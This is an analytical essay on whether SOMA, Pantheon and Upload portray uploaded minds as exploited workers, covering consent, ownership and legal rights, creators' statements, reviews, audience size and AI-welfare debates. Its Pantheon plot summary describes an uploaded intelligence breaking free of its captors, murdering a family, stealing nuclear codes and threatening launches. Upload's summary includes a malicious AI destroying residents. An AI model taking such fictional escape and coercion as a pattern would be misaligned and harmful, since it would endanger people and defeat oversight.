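Soon after Chanda gets out, he takes revenge by hacking into the tower block where Prasad lives and killing him and his whole family in a fire (Lock, 2022, *Next Time On… Pantheon season 1, episode 5*). He later tells David that he had to stop Prasad from doing to anyone else what he had done to him, but admits that he killed the rest of the family out of spite.

Chanda then anonymously sends the blueprints for uploading to the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Israel, China, Russia and Iran. He expects them to upload their best minds to fight one another, and he expects those minds to break free and join him. David points out that Chanda is now inflicting on others what he killed Prasad to prevent. Chanda also sent the blueprints before he knew about the flaw, so he has given six governments the means to make UIs that will deteriorate.

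The governments use their UIs against one another, and Chanda launches a missile at the servers running Laurie to keep her from going public. He steals nuclear codes and threatens another launch unless David surrenders to him. By the last episode of the season, according to Ready Steady Cut's *Pantheon season 1, episode 8 recap* (2022), cyberattacks are spreading and a third world war seems close. Caspian, once Maddie's friend, wants to rid the world of UIs, including her father.

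A viewer who pities Chanda in the third episode wants him to escape, but five episodes later may wish that Prasad had confined him more securely, or that nobody had ever made UI. Lock's *‘Pantheon’ Season 1, Episode 6 Recap* (2022) refers to "a new villain", apparently meaning Chanda, three episodes after the one about his looped workday. The violence could also give viewers a selfish reason to treat uploads well, which is fear of revenge. That reason doesn't protect uploads who are too weak, too well guarded or too contented to fight back.

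However, sympathy and fear can coexist. People can condemn a slave owner and still be appalled when an escaped slave murders the owner's children. The maker of Sanctuary, a website in Chanda's honor, states on it that the site doesn't endorse his actions. A devoted fan is a poor guide to the average viewer, but the example shows that the combination is possible. David's actions also count against the idea that exploited uploads are bound to turn on humanity. He dies redirecting Chanda's missile and sending Laurie's message around the world.

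Some of the UIs who serve as weapons are also victims. Before his upload, Han Ping was a political prisoner who took part in his warden's scheme to mine gold in online games. The state then uploaded both him and the warden and put them on the same team. The prisoners probably had no choice about the gold mining, in which case Ping went from one kind of forced labor to another. But his role in the plot is mainly as a combatant, and then as someone for Chanda to discuss the future of China with.

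Viewers of the whole series spend far more time watching uploads as hackers, spies and would-be gods than as employees. David leaves Logorhythms at the end of the second of sixteen episodes, and Chanda has left his desk by the fourth. Most of the remaining episodes are about the flaw, the arms race and the society that UIs eventually build.

### What was already in Ken Liu's stories

Ken Liu's website lists six of his stories as the basis for the series. Three are about Maddie: "The Gods Will Not Be Chained", "The Gods Will Not Be Slain" and "The Gods Have Not Died in Vain". The last came out in May 2015, according to Telltale Books' *The Gods Have Not Died in Vain*, so the Maddie stories were complete a few months before *SOMA* was released and more than seven years before *Pantheon* was.

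The opening story already includes David's forced work. Benjamin Hawley's *Day 520* (2025), a blog post comparing the story with the series, explains that Logorhythms scanned David's brain under the pretext of a cancer treatment. The company then made him solve a certain class of complex problems while repressing other parts of him, and he contacts his family because those parts are trying to get out. A reader's note on BookWyrm's page for *The gods will not be chained* describes the project as copying David's skill at seeing patterns, so the company wanted only his talent.

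The scan is harsher in the story than in the series, where David knows what he is agreeing to. But the story is much gentler about what happens next. Maddie and Ellen demand David back and the company simply complies, which Hawley found too convenient. In the series, they have to cripple the company first. Pope's claim to own David's mind is part of that longer fight and may well be the series' addition.

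The flaw has changed more. In the last of the three stories, Maddie studies scraps of the dead UIs' code and decides that a crippling nostalgia for the physical world drove them to destroy it. Hawley's *Day 525* (2025) admits that it is not completely clear on this point. Maddie's sister Mist, who was born in the cloud and never had a body, doesn't suffer from the nostalgia, and a businessman called Adam Ever overcomes it by willingly giving up a healthy body to be uploaded. This homesickness has little to do with how hard anyone works. The makers of the series turned it into a defect that gets worse with exertion, so every hour of labor harms a UI. Liu helped develop the series early on, so some of the changes may have been his idea.

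Chanda differs most between the stories and the series. Hawley's *Day 523* (2025) describes the Chanda of the middle story as a warmonger "without any redeeming qualities", who cuts off power supplies to start wars and wants nuclear weapons because the wars are too slow. He does resent humans for turning him into a machine intelligence. But the kidnapping, the looped workday and the calls from his mother all seem to be new in the series, and they give viewers most of their reasons to sympathize with him despite the murders.

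## Upload: a company that owns its dead customers

Horizen, the technology company in *Upload*, mostly wants its dead customers to keep spending, whereas the companies in *Pantheon* upload engineers to get work out of them. Horizen's uploaded customers can't legally hold jobs for most of the series, which introduces the idea of working uploads gradually, through an election plot, a lawsuit and an advertisement.

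### Who pays for Lakeview

Lakeview is Horizen's virtual country hotel. Residents can change the weather with a dial, but many extras cost money. In *Upload*, a book chapter on the first season, Bhargava mentions that Nathan Brown has to buy the coffee he likes from his own fridge.

Nathan's account belongs to his girlfriend, Ingrid, who is alive and rich. Most other residents also depend on a living parent or partner. Ingrid controls what Nathan buys, wears and eats, and in the third episode she threatens to delete his account if he won't do as she wants. Later his mother takes him away on a hard drive to look for an afterlife the family can afford, and Ingrid says "he's my property". Marinotti and Lubin (2021), in *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, point out that Horizen's customers are the living, who pay it for a simulation of someone they love.

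The cheapest plan allows two gigabytes of data a month. Its residents, the "2 Gigs", live on a gloomy lower floor without an "angel", Horizen's name for a customer service agent like Nora. Thinking uses data, and a resident who runs out freezes until somebody pays. Bhargava describes a boy who can't read past the five free pages of his Harry Potter book. Nathan joins the 2 Gigs at the end of the first season, after leaving Ingrid and borrowing money from a friend. When Nora admits her feelings for him, he can't answer because his data has run out. Ingrid gives him another gigabyte, then tells him something so upsetting that he uses it all on one word.

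It's unclear how much freezing harms anyone. A frozen resident feels no pain and doesn't notice the wait, but he loses time with the living, who get older while he is switched off, and he has to pay extra for being worried or angry. One resident, Dylan, died as a child and has looked twelve for six years because his family hasn't bought the upgrades that would let him grow up.

Nora tells Nathan that Horizen couldn't keep improving its technology without charging premium fees. "It's called capitalism", she says. Servers do cost money, which is a reason to charge for extras such as golf and coffee, but not a reason to let an account holder delete a man.

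### Why uploads have no rights

Nathan accepts Horizen's terms of service on a hospital gurney after a car crash, while Ingrid tells him to "just sign the thing, okay?" According to Marinotti and Lubin, accepting them means he gives up his legal personhood and can no longer own property, make contracts or go to court. Uploads also can't vote.

Marinotti and Lubin think that California law as it stood would uphold such terms. A court there can refuse to enforce a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if the bargaining power was unequal and the terms are overly harsh or one-sided. They argue that courts that don't regard uploads as persons wouldn't recognize harshness towards them. This may be too pessimistic, because California courts consider whether a term was unconscionable when the parties made the contract, and Nathan was then alive and had the same rights as anyone else. His bigger problem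 is that, once dead, he can't bring the case himself, and Ingrid has little reason to bring it for him.

Horizen's staff have powers over Nathan that no landlord has over a tenant. Nora can put him to sleep with a stylus. Anyone with access to his memory files can view, damage or delete them, and somebody deletes a few to hide why he died. Nora's manager, Lucy, can watch residents even when they have switched on privacy mode. In the second season, Horizen uses an attack by anti-technology activists as an excuse to reduce residents' privacy. It also develops a program called Mind Frisk to search their minds and dreams and sell what it finds. Nathan's friend Luke, an army veteran, has sexual dreams about his angel, Aleesha, and her boss posts them online.

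The company also owns whatever residents create, which Marinotti and Lubin say includes golf shots, pranks and prose. They connect this with the US Copyright Office's policy of registering only works by human beings. In 2020, a court in Shenzhen found that stories written by a program called Dreamwriter deserved copyright, but gave the rights to Tencent, the company that had created the program. By the same reasoning, an upload's work would deserve copyright, but the rights would go to the company that created the upload.

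Marinotti and Lubin go on to warn of "a virtual form of servitude", because Horizen could threaten residents with deletion to make them produce intellectual work forever. The law would permit this, they argue, but nobody does it to Nathan in the first season. He says he wishes he could keep working, and Nora reminds him, "you're not allowed." If Horizen keeps the rights to the best golf shots he plays for fun, he has a grievance, but he hasn't been forced to work.

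Other lawyers have found the series useful too. In *Orphan consciousness*, Grossman (2022) reports on the Gikii conference, where speakers asked whether uploads could opt out and whether anyone could murder them. Paul Bernal compared uploads to "orphan works", whose copyright owners nobody can trace, and asked what rights a mind would have if everyone had forgotten whose it was. The speakers also discussed property, and Grossman notes that English law bans perpetual trusts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to avoid Nathan's situation by leaving money for his own upkeep, since the money would have to last as long as he did.

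Activists in the series want everyone to have the right to be uploaded. Marinotti and Lubin object that these activists do nothing for people who are already uploaded, and are in effect demanding entry to "a labor camp and retail shop for consciousnesses". The first season shows the retail shop but not yet the labor camp.

### Freeyond and the voters

Before he died, Nathan was writing software for a free afterlife, which threatened a $600 billion industry. He had secretly given a copy to Ingrid's father, Oliver Kannerman. David Choak, a billionaire who also has a home in Lakeview, was responsible for Nathan's murder.

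The software becomes the basis of Freeyond, which offers poor people a free afterlife. In the second season, Nathan and Nora discover that Freeyond has one branch each in New York and Los Angeles but hundreds in swing states such as Pennsylvania and Florida. Bondi explains in *The cast and creator of Upload on that "blowout" finale* that wealthy conservatives want poor residents of those states to upload because people who upload lose their votes.

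The Review Geek's *Ticking Clock*, a recap of the third season's opening episode, describes customers walking into a Freeyond shop and coming out headless. Uploading always destroys the head, but Freeyond has no plans to run these people afterwards. Digital Trends' *Upload season 3’s ending, explained* gives the aim as eliminating 10,000 voters. Nathan and Nora stop the killing partway and set out to deliver the hard drives holding the scans to the victims' families.

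The victims of the mass murder and election-rigging are living people, but the motive is labor. According to the newsletter Snowwatch, the billionaires want to swing a vote on a policy that would let uploads work, which would give the billionaires an army of "digital slaves". Soap Central's *Upload Season 3 recap* (2025) likewise says that Choak and Kannerman meant to replace employees with compliant uploads. Soap Central is a careless source, since it moves an evil AI from the fourth season into the third, but it agrees with Snowwatch on the motive.

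The scheme has some logic, since poor workers would probably be the first to lose their jobs to uploads and so have good reason to vote against the policy. But it is also far-fetched. William Schwartz of Book & Film Globe, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, complained that ordinary people in the series will believe almost anything, yet matter so much to democracy that Horizen is willing to murder them. Viewers also have to follow the murders and the election before they get to the exploited uploads, and could easily remember only the murders.

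### What the lawsuit was about

By the third season there are two Nathans. One has downloaded himself into a cloned body to investigate Freeyond. The other is an older backup that Tinsley, a new angel, started in Lakeview because she thought she had lost him.

Recaps disagree about the lawsuit that ends the season. TV Insider's *‘Upload’ Showrunner Greg Daniels Answers Burning Questions & Teases Season 4 Hopes* describes a case against Horizen for illegally copying uploads. TV Week's *AI looms large in the fourth and final season* says that Nathan and Nora hoped to establish human rights for uploads. But Lock's *Upload Season 3 Ending Explained* (2023) and Digital Trends describe a claim for damages by the families of people who died in the Freeyond scheme.

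Lock and Digital Trends are the best sources on the trial because their version is the most detailed and explains the other two. Holden, the lawyer, represents only her own clients. Her main witness is a doctor whom the afterlife business had paid to sabotage the first download, and a delivery robot carrying explosives kills him before he can testify. Ingrid replaces him. She is supposed to connect Choak with Freeyond, but she breaks down and reveals that there are two Nathans, so the copying comes out during the trial even though it wasn't the reason for the suit. Nora hoped the suit would lead to rights for uploads.

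Aleesha and Luke steal files from a Horizen executive, and the company quickly settles, paying each family $1 million. The evidence stays sealed, so Nora can't publish it, and uploads still aren't legal persons.

A case like this could hardly have resolved whether a scan of a dead customer would be a person. When someone wrongfully causes a death, the law generally lets the family claim compensation, since the dead can't. A court can therefore make a company pay for killing a customer without answering that question. A private settlement decides even less, because it doesn't bind any later court.

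Horizen's guards arrest the downloaded Nathan as he leaves the courthouse. He has a body again, but he can't produce valid identification and the law doesn't recognize him as a person. CinemaBlend's *Upload Season 3 Ending Explained* (2023) adds that only one version of a mind may legally run at a time. Horizen also seizes the other Nathan and starts destroying duplicates in Lakeview.

The rule against duplicates would prevent the collapse in wages that Shulman and Bostrom expect from cheap copying, so a living programmer might welcome it. But it is terrible for a duplicate who already exists. The second Nathan did nothing wrong, since a Horizen employee started him without asking either Nathan, and the company obeys the law by deleting someone.

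### Workload

The third season closes with an advertisement. Horizen has renamed itself Betta, keeping the old name for a unit that will absorb lawsuits. One of its new products, Workload, lets uploads spend the afterlife doing dull clerical jobs. Lock interprets this as the bosses finally getting their way.

Luke has already tried working by then. When the government stops paying for veterans to live in Lakeview, he takes an illicit telephone sales job in the Grey Market, a virtual black market, and is briefly kidnapped. Much like a migrant without a work permit, he is banned from working but still needs money, so he takes a job where nobody will protect him.

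The fourth and final season, released in August 2025, has four episodes. In the second, "Workload", Luke and the Lakeview Nathan do a "mind-numbing job" for money, according to Show Snob's *Upload season 4, episode 2 recap*. Nathan has married Ingrid, and they are saving for a honeymoon. If he can quit, his work is not forced labor. Luke's position is more doubtful because he has lost the funding that kept him in Lakeview. Many living people also work to pay for housing, but they may be able to stay with a friend if they lose it, while an upload can't exist without a server.

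In the same episode, Horizen's living staff are expecting layoffs. Lucy announces that there won't be any and that the company is instead offering everyone a free upload into Workload. There are also free donuts, which Tinsley can't resist, and Horizen uploads her without giving her a choice.

If Tinsley then has to work, hers is the clearest case of forced labor in the series. *Upload* treats it as a joke about donuts, although her employer has killed her and put her in a workplace without her agreement, much as Alliance did to Chanda in *Pantheon*.

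Elsewhere in the season, Horizen is holding the downloaded Nathan at a secret facility, where it makes him answer the same questions over and over, as Simon and Catherine do with Wan in *SOMA*. The experiments eventually kill him. Aleesha argues for humane treatment of uploads, but her colleagues still think of them as less than human. When a malicious AI starts absorbing paying residents and destroying 2 Gigs, Horizen decides to erase Lakeview and everyone in it. Friendlier AIs save most of the residents and take over running Lakeview.

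This gets rid of bad management but doesn't settle whether residents have rights. The surviving Nathan downloads into a body and lives with Ingrid, and Snowwatch complains that the series never explains how that became legal. CGMagazine's *Upload Season 4 Review* liked the ending far more, but also thought the series had never fully explored corporate control. Since the two reviews disagree about much else, this criticism is probably fair.

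### Boris Netherlands and A.I. Guy

A.I. Guy, the hotel's hardest worker, is a software servant rather than an upload. He can be in many places at once, and he has the face of an actor called Boris Netherlands. In The A.V. Club's *Greg Daniels on how Upload ties into The Office*, the series' creator explains that the company paid Boris $1,200 to scan his face and likeness, built its assistant from the scan and never paid him again.

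The company copied Boris's appearance but not his mind. He is still alive, and Nora meets him in the second season. He may have made a terrible deal, especially if he didn't realize that the $1,200 he was paid would let the company use his appearance for an entire hotel staff, but he isn't trapped in Lakeview and nobody is making him work there. Hollywood actors were on strike partly over this kind of scanning when the third season came out in October 2023. Someone could fully agree with the actors and still believe that no computer program can be wronged.

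A.I. Guy starts out following line-by-line programming, but by the third season he has outgrown it and has to learn from people. According to The Cinemaholic's *Upload Season 3 Episode 3 and 4 Recap*, the A.I. Guys begin asking for days off and lunch breaks, and strangers outside Lakeview offer good money for a captured one. They are owned and seem to work without pay. Nathan spends the first season bored in a luxury hotel, so if the A.I. Guys can feel anything, they have a stronger complaint about working conditions than he does.

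Sympathy for A.I. Guy is also more relevant to the question of chatbots than sympathy for Nathan, because A.I. Guy doesn't continue any human being's life. He is a popular character. A critic from The Hindu, quoted on Rotten Tomatoes, listed the characters she still enjoyed spending time with and ended with "most importantly A.I. Guy". But viewers may enjoy him as a funny servant without wanting him to have time off.

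### Victims or competitors

Daniels has said that one of the third season's big questions is whether digital people will "be allowed to take jobs from real people". That wording implies that the living are the ones who need protection. Snowwatch's phrase "digital slaves" describes the same policy from the digital people's point of view.

Both descriptions can be right. Much of the danger uploads pose to living workers comes from how easy they are to exploit. Horizen could give them running time instead of wages, and they couldn't sue or take their skills to a competitor. With a minimum wage and a right to leave, they would be less of a threat, but still something of one, because they could afford to work for less than Nora does.

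The ban on uploads working is a cruder way to protect the living, and it hurts uploads like Luke who need an income. People might support such a ban because they pity exploited uploads or because they don't want to compete with the dead. The layoffs episode makes living workers and uploads hard to separate, since Horizen solves its staffing problem by turning employees like Tinsley into uploads.

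For most of the series, though, the workers on screen are alive. Nora works in what Grossman calls an "open plan corporate dystopia", where colleagues gossip about the residents they monitor. She struggles to pay for heating while Nathan adjusts the temperature of his virtual shower. Aleesha works several jobs until she accepts a promotion that will tie her more closely to Horizen. A viewer angered by the treatment of workers may well be thinking of these two women, and may even resent the dead residents they have to look after.

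### What the jokes do

When Nora first welcomes Nathan to Lakeview, she promises him "timeless Americana", and he asks whether there are any slaves. She assures him it is open to all races and religions. He is joking about the past, but his girlfriend can now have him deleted, which neither of them mentions.

The psychologists Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argued in 2010 that people find a wrong funny when it also seems harmless. If so, a joke like Nathan's works only on an audience that already recognizes slavery as wrong, and only while nobody seems badly hurt. In *Upload*, usually nobody does. The scanner blows Nathan's head off, in a scene Bhargava finds both visceral and comic, and he wakes up in a very nice hotel. Ingrid yells "Tech support!" when she and Nathan can't get sex to work.

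Tinsley's and Chanda's employers both upload them by force. Few viewers could laugh at Chanda's surgery. Tinsley's upload is no less wrong, but the donuts make it easier for the audience to laugh and move on to the next scene.

Many of the jokes also treat Horizen like a phone company. CGMagazine thought the sharpest laughs came from "procedures and policies rubbing against human needs". Anyone who has run out of data understands the 2 Gigs immediately, but as a fellow customer, so the resulting anger may be about prices and privacy and may not be very deep. Amazon doesn't seem worried by it, since its own page about the series promises all the comforts of a world-class resort, "Provided you can afford it", and then gives the price of a Prime membership.

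The love story also competes for attention. Pajiba's affectionate review said friendship and romance had overtaken "the pitch-black comedy of paying for functional brain time".

A determined viewer can still take the wrongs seriously. Marinotti and Lubin wrote about servitude in response to *Upload*, though they are legal scholars and added the idea of endless forced labor themselves. Snowwatch was furious that the finale left the injustices unresolved. For a more casual viewer, the comedy probably makes the wrongs easier to recognize but less upsetting.

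### The three works compared

The table applies the five-part yardstick to the main cases, after the preliminary question of whether the upload is working at all.

| | *SOMA*: Wan | *Pantheon*: Kim and Chanda | *Upload*: Lakeview residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working? | No, interrogated | Yes, for their old employers | Officially barred until Workload |
| Consent | To the scan, not the questioning | Kim to the scan only; Chanda to nothing | Nathan signs while dying; Tinsley has no choice |
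| Pay | Doesn't apply | Apparently none | Some in Workload; Horizen owns what residents create |
| Freedom to leave | None | Only by escaping with other uploads' help | Depends on money, another server and the account holder |
| Ownership of the mind | No legal owner, but whoever has the terminal controls him | Logorhythms claims Kim as intellectual property; Alliance holds Chanda captive | Horizen owns it; the account holder can have it deleted |
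| Control of memory | Every run starts from the same scan | Logorhythms blocks Kim's memories; Alliance resets Chanda's | Staff can view, delete and restore memories |

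## What makers, critics and campaigners said about the three works

Thomas Grip, Craig Silverstein and Greg Daniels have all publicly explained their aims for their works. In the statements that follow, none of them calls an upload a wronged worker. When they talk about people cheated or put out of work through technology, they mean living people.

### Frictional Games on pain and consciousness

Shortly before *SOMA* came out, Frictional Games described the ideas behind it in *The complex philosophical conundrums fueling PS4 sci-fi horror SOMA* on PlayStation Blog. The studio began with the problem of other minds. People know their own experiences directly but can only infer that anyone else has them. We infer this easily about one another because we look and behave alike. A robot that behaves like a person is a harder case, and the studio asked whether a machine that is probably conscious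 should "get the same rights as us".

No other maker's statement comes as close to a political demand. Equal rights would presumably include the right to refuse work, but the studio didn't mention work. It then discussed stroke patients who can't tell that one of their arms is paralyzed, and the danger of an AI that values only paper clips. Someone who read the post before playing would have read about conscious machines as possible holders of rights and, a few paragraphs later, about powerful machines as a threat to the world.

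Grip told the trade site Game Developer that inflicting pain is wrong because of what the pain is like for whoever feels it. Nobody can wrong a metal can, he argued, and a robot's cries matter only if the robot has experiences. This is a sensible account of cruelty, and it covers Carl Semken, whom the player can leave screaming in a broken machine. But on its own it gives players no particular reason to object to forced labor like Vinod Chanda's in *Pantheon*. Chanda feels fine at his desk, but his employer still wrongs him because he never agreed to be there and can't leave.

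Grip also said that the game's choices weren't there to make the story branch. He thinks people prefer to move past troubling things without thinking about them, and a choice forces them to stop. Players are never told whether they chose well. A player could finish the game convinced that copied minds are people, or that they are elaborate recordings, and would have understood it either way.

Frictional Games said in *SOMA Two Years Later* (2017) that it wanted people to come out of its games "feeling changed", although it knew this wouldn't happen to everyone. Later, in *Amnesia*, a PlayStation Blog post promoting another of its games, the studio recalled wondering whether a game could make players question the nature of consciousness, and concluded that it could.

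Comments under the 2017 post give some idea of how *SOMA* changed people. One player had just replayed it and decided that, even if there is an afterlife, whoever goes there will only be a copy. Another linked to a post about becoming a happier person because of the game. These are devoted fans, and the game changed how they felt about death and their own lives, not how they thought anyone should treat an upload.

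A player who disliked the experience may have come closer to that. In his one-year post on *SOMA*, Grip quotes the player's refund request, which describes crying at having to hurt "an innocent robot" without knowing why. The request is better evidence that some players were too upset to continue than a machine-made summary of Grip's talk. The player clearly saw the robot as a victim, though not as an employee.

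Grip's description of the game has hardly changed. In 2016 he said the whole idea was to give players a first-person view of "disturbing philosophical musings". In December 2025, when he announced the studio's next game, *ONTOS*, he said *SOMA* "tackled consciousness", according to Gematsu's *Kepler Interactive and Frictional Games announce sci-fi mystery thriller ONTOS* (2025).

### Craig Silverstein on living with uploads

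When Supanova asked Silverstein what drew him to the story, he said he had been looking for material for an adult animated drama that started out grounded. His answer was not about labor, although he had more reason than Grip to discuss it, since two of his main characters are engineers whose employers keep them working after death.

In Freethink's *Pantheon creator Craig Silverstein on uploading our brains to the internet*, Silverstein calls himself a "techno-realist". He was more interested in how people and uploaded intelligences (UIs) would live together, and didn't want to tell another story about an AI that wakes up and wipes out humanity. His writers called the tone "Rainbow Mirror", in contrast to the gloomy anthology series *Black Mirror*.

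In the same article, the journalist writes that companies wipe their UIs' memories so that they go on working "like enslaved algorithms". Silverstein's own comment on this part of the plot is about a study of master chess players, which found that the emotional as well as the analytical parts of their brains were active. The study helps explain why Logorhythms gets better work out of David Kim after restoring his feelings, but it isn't about whether the company should have been making him work.

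The second season explores a machine tax, and Silverstein thinks society should have some way to adapt and benefit if automation and AI replace a lot of jobs. Such a tax would share the gains from machines' work among living people, which is reasonable if the machines are tools. But it would do nothing for an upload like David, who would still be working for no pay while other people divided the proceeds.

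But he clearly thinks of UIs as people, and his questions are about uploads who are already free. He wonders what a life sentence would mean for a murderer who might never die, and whether soulmates would stay together for a thousand years.

Ken Liu, who wrote the stories *Pantheon* is based on, argues in ChinaTalk's *Ken Liu on AI and Freedom* that humans have always put parts of their minds into the things they make and then let those things change them.

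Silverstein's remarks make it harder to argue that he set out to campaign for uploaded workers, though they partly reflect interviewers' questions about the future of technology. Pantheon still shows the chief executive of Logorhythms claiming David's mind as company property, whether or not Silverstein mentions it.

### Greg Daniels on a for-profit heaven

Daniels talks about economics more directly than the other two. He told The A.V. Club in October 2023 that people expect heaven to be just, and that a heaven run by technology companies for profit won't necessarily be. He thought a story with that premise was bound to include a lot about inequality and to show that capitalism does more for the owners of big technology companies than for "your average consumer or worker".

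In *Upload*, those workers are mostly living people like Nora. When the interviewer brought up A.I. Guy and the actor whose face he has, Daniels talked about how badly the company had paid the actor but didn't mention what it might owe A.I. Guy.

Daniels was concerned about A.I. Guy's moral education. He said developers should take as much care to make an AI good as they would with a teenager, rather than just feed it a mass of misinformation. In Television Academy's *My 7 Shows* (2025), he said he hoped people had trained good AIs to be more powerful than the slightly bad ones. Both remarks are about how AIs will treat humans.

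He also takes the side of the living when he asks whether digital people will take jobs from "real people", though the remark was offhand. Elsewhere in the interview he is much warmer towards uploads. He says once the writers treated the second Nathan as another person, insecure about the memories he was missing, "you start to actually care about both of them".

Daniels also comes closest of the three to calling an upload a victim. Before the last season, he told Television Academy that Nathan "has been wronged by a lot of people". But Nathan's main complaints are that somebody murdered him and that Horizen has locked him up. Daniels was promising a romantic ending and wanted viewers to care about uploads as friends and lovers. There is no sign that he thought of uploads as workers.

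### Slavery, grief and capitalism in the reviews

Some viewers connected the shows with labor without the makers' help. In an essay on *Pantheon* that draws on readings from a media studies class, the student Allie Demetrick describes "a workforce that never sleeps, doesn't need pay". Demetrick argues that the company talks about innovation and immortality but really wants control and profit. Someone replied that *Upload* also deals with consent and digital slavery.

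But the discussion soon moved on. The person who had brought up *Upload* turned to John Lennon's voice on a recent Beatles song and Carrie Fisher's posthumous appearance in *Star Wars*, and others wrote about apps that imitate dead relatives. When a reader asked whether *Pantheon* was mainly a critique of capitalist control, Demetrick answered that one of its main points was "more about identity", and that capitalism made the technology possible in the series. Even the person who had argued in detail that the series was about slavery didn't think slavery was its main subject.

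The reviewer for Snowwatch, the newsletter that wrote of "digital slaves" in *Upload*, was angriest that kinder AIs end up running Lakeview in the final season. AI was "quite literally destroying the real world", the reviewer wrote, so it was out of touch to offer smarter and more empathetic AI as a cure for greed. This reviewer pities uploads but detests AI, so sympathy for Nathan doesn't necessarily turn into sympathy for chatbots.

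Early reviews of *Pantheon* are based on its first four episodes, which include Chanda's looped workday. Berman, writing in Time, compared the series with *Severance*, a drama about office workers who can't remember their jobs at home. She thought both showed how a dream of escaping the workplace could become a prison, and that uploading in *Pantheon* would benefit corporations more than ordinary people. But she thought the richest question was whether an upload's existence is a human life. Tallerico, at RogerEbert.com, asked how people might use uploaded minds "in nefarious ways" and was reminded of *The Matrix*. He invited readers to imagine a machine that doesn't know it's a machine. Chanda would instead describe himself as a man who hadn't realised he had died.

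Other critics said little about the work that uploads do. PopMatters has one sentence about David continuing to serve the company, in a long essay about love, loss and what humans might turn into. *Imagining the Digital Afterlife*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, introduces *Pantheon* with questions about whether an upload would still be human, and whether people would use the technology to build a paradise or to find new ways of destroying each other.

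*Upload* could easily provoke anger on behalf of the living rather than pity for the uploads. The A.V. Club's interviewer admired the series' critiques of capitalism and described its world as barely habitable for anyone but a wealthy few. Snowwatch also complained about meager wages and printed food. Comments like these are about exploitation, but mostly the exploitation of Nora and her neighbors.

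Critics of *SOMA* usually describe it much as Frictional does. Tampere University's *The Ending of SOMA*, for example, says the game is about what it means to be human. Bullet Points Monthly (2024) comes closer to discussing business. It points out that "continuity", the game's word for a mind's survival through copying, is also engineers' term for a firm's ability to keep operating after a disruption. In that jargon, sending the crew's minds into space is "asset protection". The observation is clever, but it concerns owning minds rather than making them work, since a company can protect an asset without using it.

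The Substack essay on *SOMA* that accuses players of harming the characters also makes a strong charge of exploitation, which it illustrates with a farm rather than an office. The essayist writes that battery chickens and dairy cows exist so that others can feed on them, much as game characters go round in their loops for the benefit of players.

These dozen or so critics, students and bloggers show that ordinary viewers can find the labor reading in *Pantheon* and *Upload*. None of them finds it in *SOMA*, which fits with Brandon Wan not working. They can't tell us how common any of these readings was, because people who write about a series are unusually interested in it, and reviewers often choose a theme that will make a good article.

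### How many people saw them

Frictional counted a little over 450,000 copies of *SOMA* after one year and 650,000 after two. Both totals include people who got the game through a monthly subscription bundle, and the second counts every download as a sale. In early 2021, the studio announced that the game had passed a million copies on PC, and "quite a lot more" with PlayStation 4 and Xbox One included (Frictional Games, 2021). People were still playing it in 2026, when its Steam page had nearly 36,000 user reviews, over 300 of them from the previous month.

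This is a big success for a studio that had about 16 full-time staff in 2017, but even if a different American adult had bought each of those million PC copies, more than 99% of American adults would not own one. Sales are also only a rough guide to how many people saw the scene with Wan. One commenter on the 2017 post bought the game twice, first for PC, where they gave up because of glitches, and then for PlayStation, where they finished it a year later. Another had watched the whole game on YouTube without playing it.

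*Upload* probably had the largest audience of the three, but the evidence comes mainly from its creator, Daniels, who was promoting a new season. He told The A.V. Club that it was "the number one half-hour show on Prime Video" and had a large and very international audience. He gave no viewing figures, and a show can top the half-hour category on one service without being among the most popular on television.

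He said this before the third season started. Viewers had seen Lakeview, the 2 Gigs and the Freeyond plot, but not the advertisement for Workload or the episode where Horizen uploads Tinsley. The ranking therefore measures the audience for a series about dead customers that had so far shown little about employees being uploaded after death.

Daniels also complained that people didn't talk about *Upload* for long, because Amazon had been releasing each season all at once and viewers watched it in one go. He was therefore trying two episodes a week. A large audience that didn't discuss the show could still have changed its own mind about uploads, but it is less likely to have changed the minds of people who never watched.

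*Pantheon* had a much harder time reaching viewers. It started in September 2022 on AMC+, which Freethink notes had only a fraction of its big competitors' subscribers. By January 9, 2023, AMC had dropped the second season and taken the first off its service, according to Sci-Fi Bulletin's *AMC+ scrap Pantheon season 2* (2023). AMC had already paid for the second season. The reviews were good, and Animation Magazine mentions a perfect score on Rotten Tomatoes, but the company was short of money. Cartoon Brew reports that it had told the US financial regulator to expect $300–400 million in programming write-offs.

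The second season of *Pantheon* finally came out in October 2023, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Pantheon — Season 2*, and Netflix later picked up the series. Freethink describes a steadily growing cult following, which seems plausible but isn't quantified.

The dates matter because *Pantheon* depicts uploads as exploited workers much more clearly than *SOMA* or *Upload* does. The series left AMC+ about six weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so hardly anyone could legally watch it while millions of people were first talking to a chatbot. If concern for digital minds rose in the first half of 2023, *Pantheon* can't have had much to do with it. An effect after the series moved to Netflix is more plausible.

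### The works in arguments about AI

*Pantheon* might have influenced the public indirectly if people who argue about the treatment of AI had taken up its ideas. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, which covers AI consciousness and moral status, the subject went from a niche interest to one that a growing number of researchers, AI developers and funders took seriously in 2025.

Some of what the newsletter reports sounds a lot like labor protection, which also deals with pay and the freedom to leave. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, introduced a "bail button" for distressed behavior, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned exit rights for AI models in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations. A comment under the newsletter lists a research project on economic rights for AI called "Should We Give AIs a Wallet?"

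But the newsletter's account of Anthropic's program doesn't mention *SOMA*, *Pantheon* or *Upload*. It describes the program as following on from the company's support for a 2024 report on AI welfare. It also notes, again without naming a television series as an influence, that the European Union's code of practice for AI companies lists risks to non-human welfare among those to consider, in line with recommendations from people at Anima International, an animal protection group, and others.

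The newsletter's June 2026 issue, signed by Will, Mitch and colleagues, was an even better occasion to mention a story about uploading. Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, had announced what it called the first emulation of a fruit fly's whole brain in a simulated body, and said it eventually hoped to emulate a human brain. Its chief executive said the company ran each simulation as briefly as possible, partly because nobody knew what the fly might be experiencing. One critic objected that the demonstration wasn't really an upload. The newsletter's summary covered all of this but didn't mention SOMA, Pantheon or Upload.

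Examples in the same issue suggest that people also get their ideas about AI consciousness from sources other than shows like *Pantheon*, including chatbots and history. The biologist Richard Dawkins became convinced that Claude was conscious after talking to it for three days. When Pope Leo XIV wrote in an encyclical that AI systems have no experiences, the researcher Cameron Berg replied that the pope was showing the same overconfidence that the encyclical condemned in the Church's long defense of slavery.

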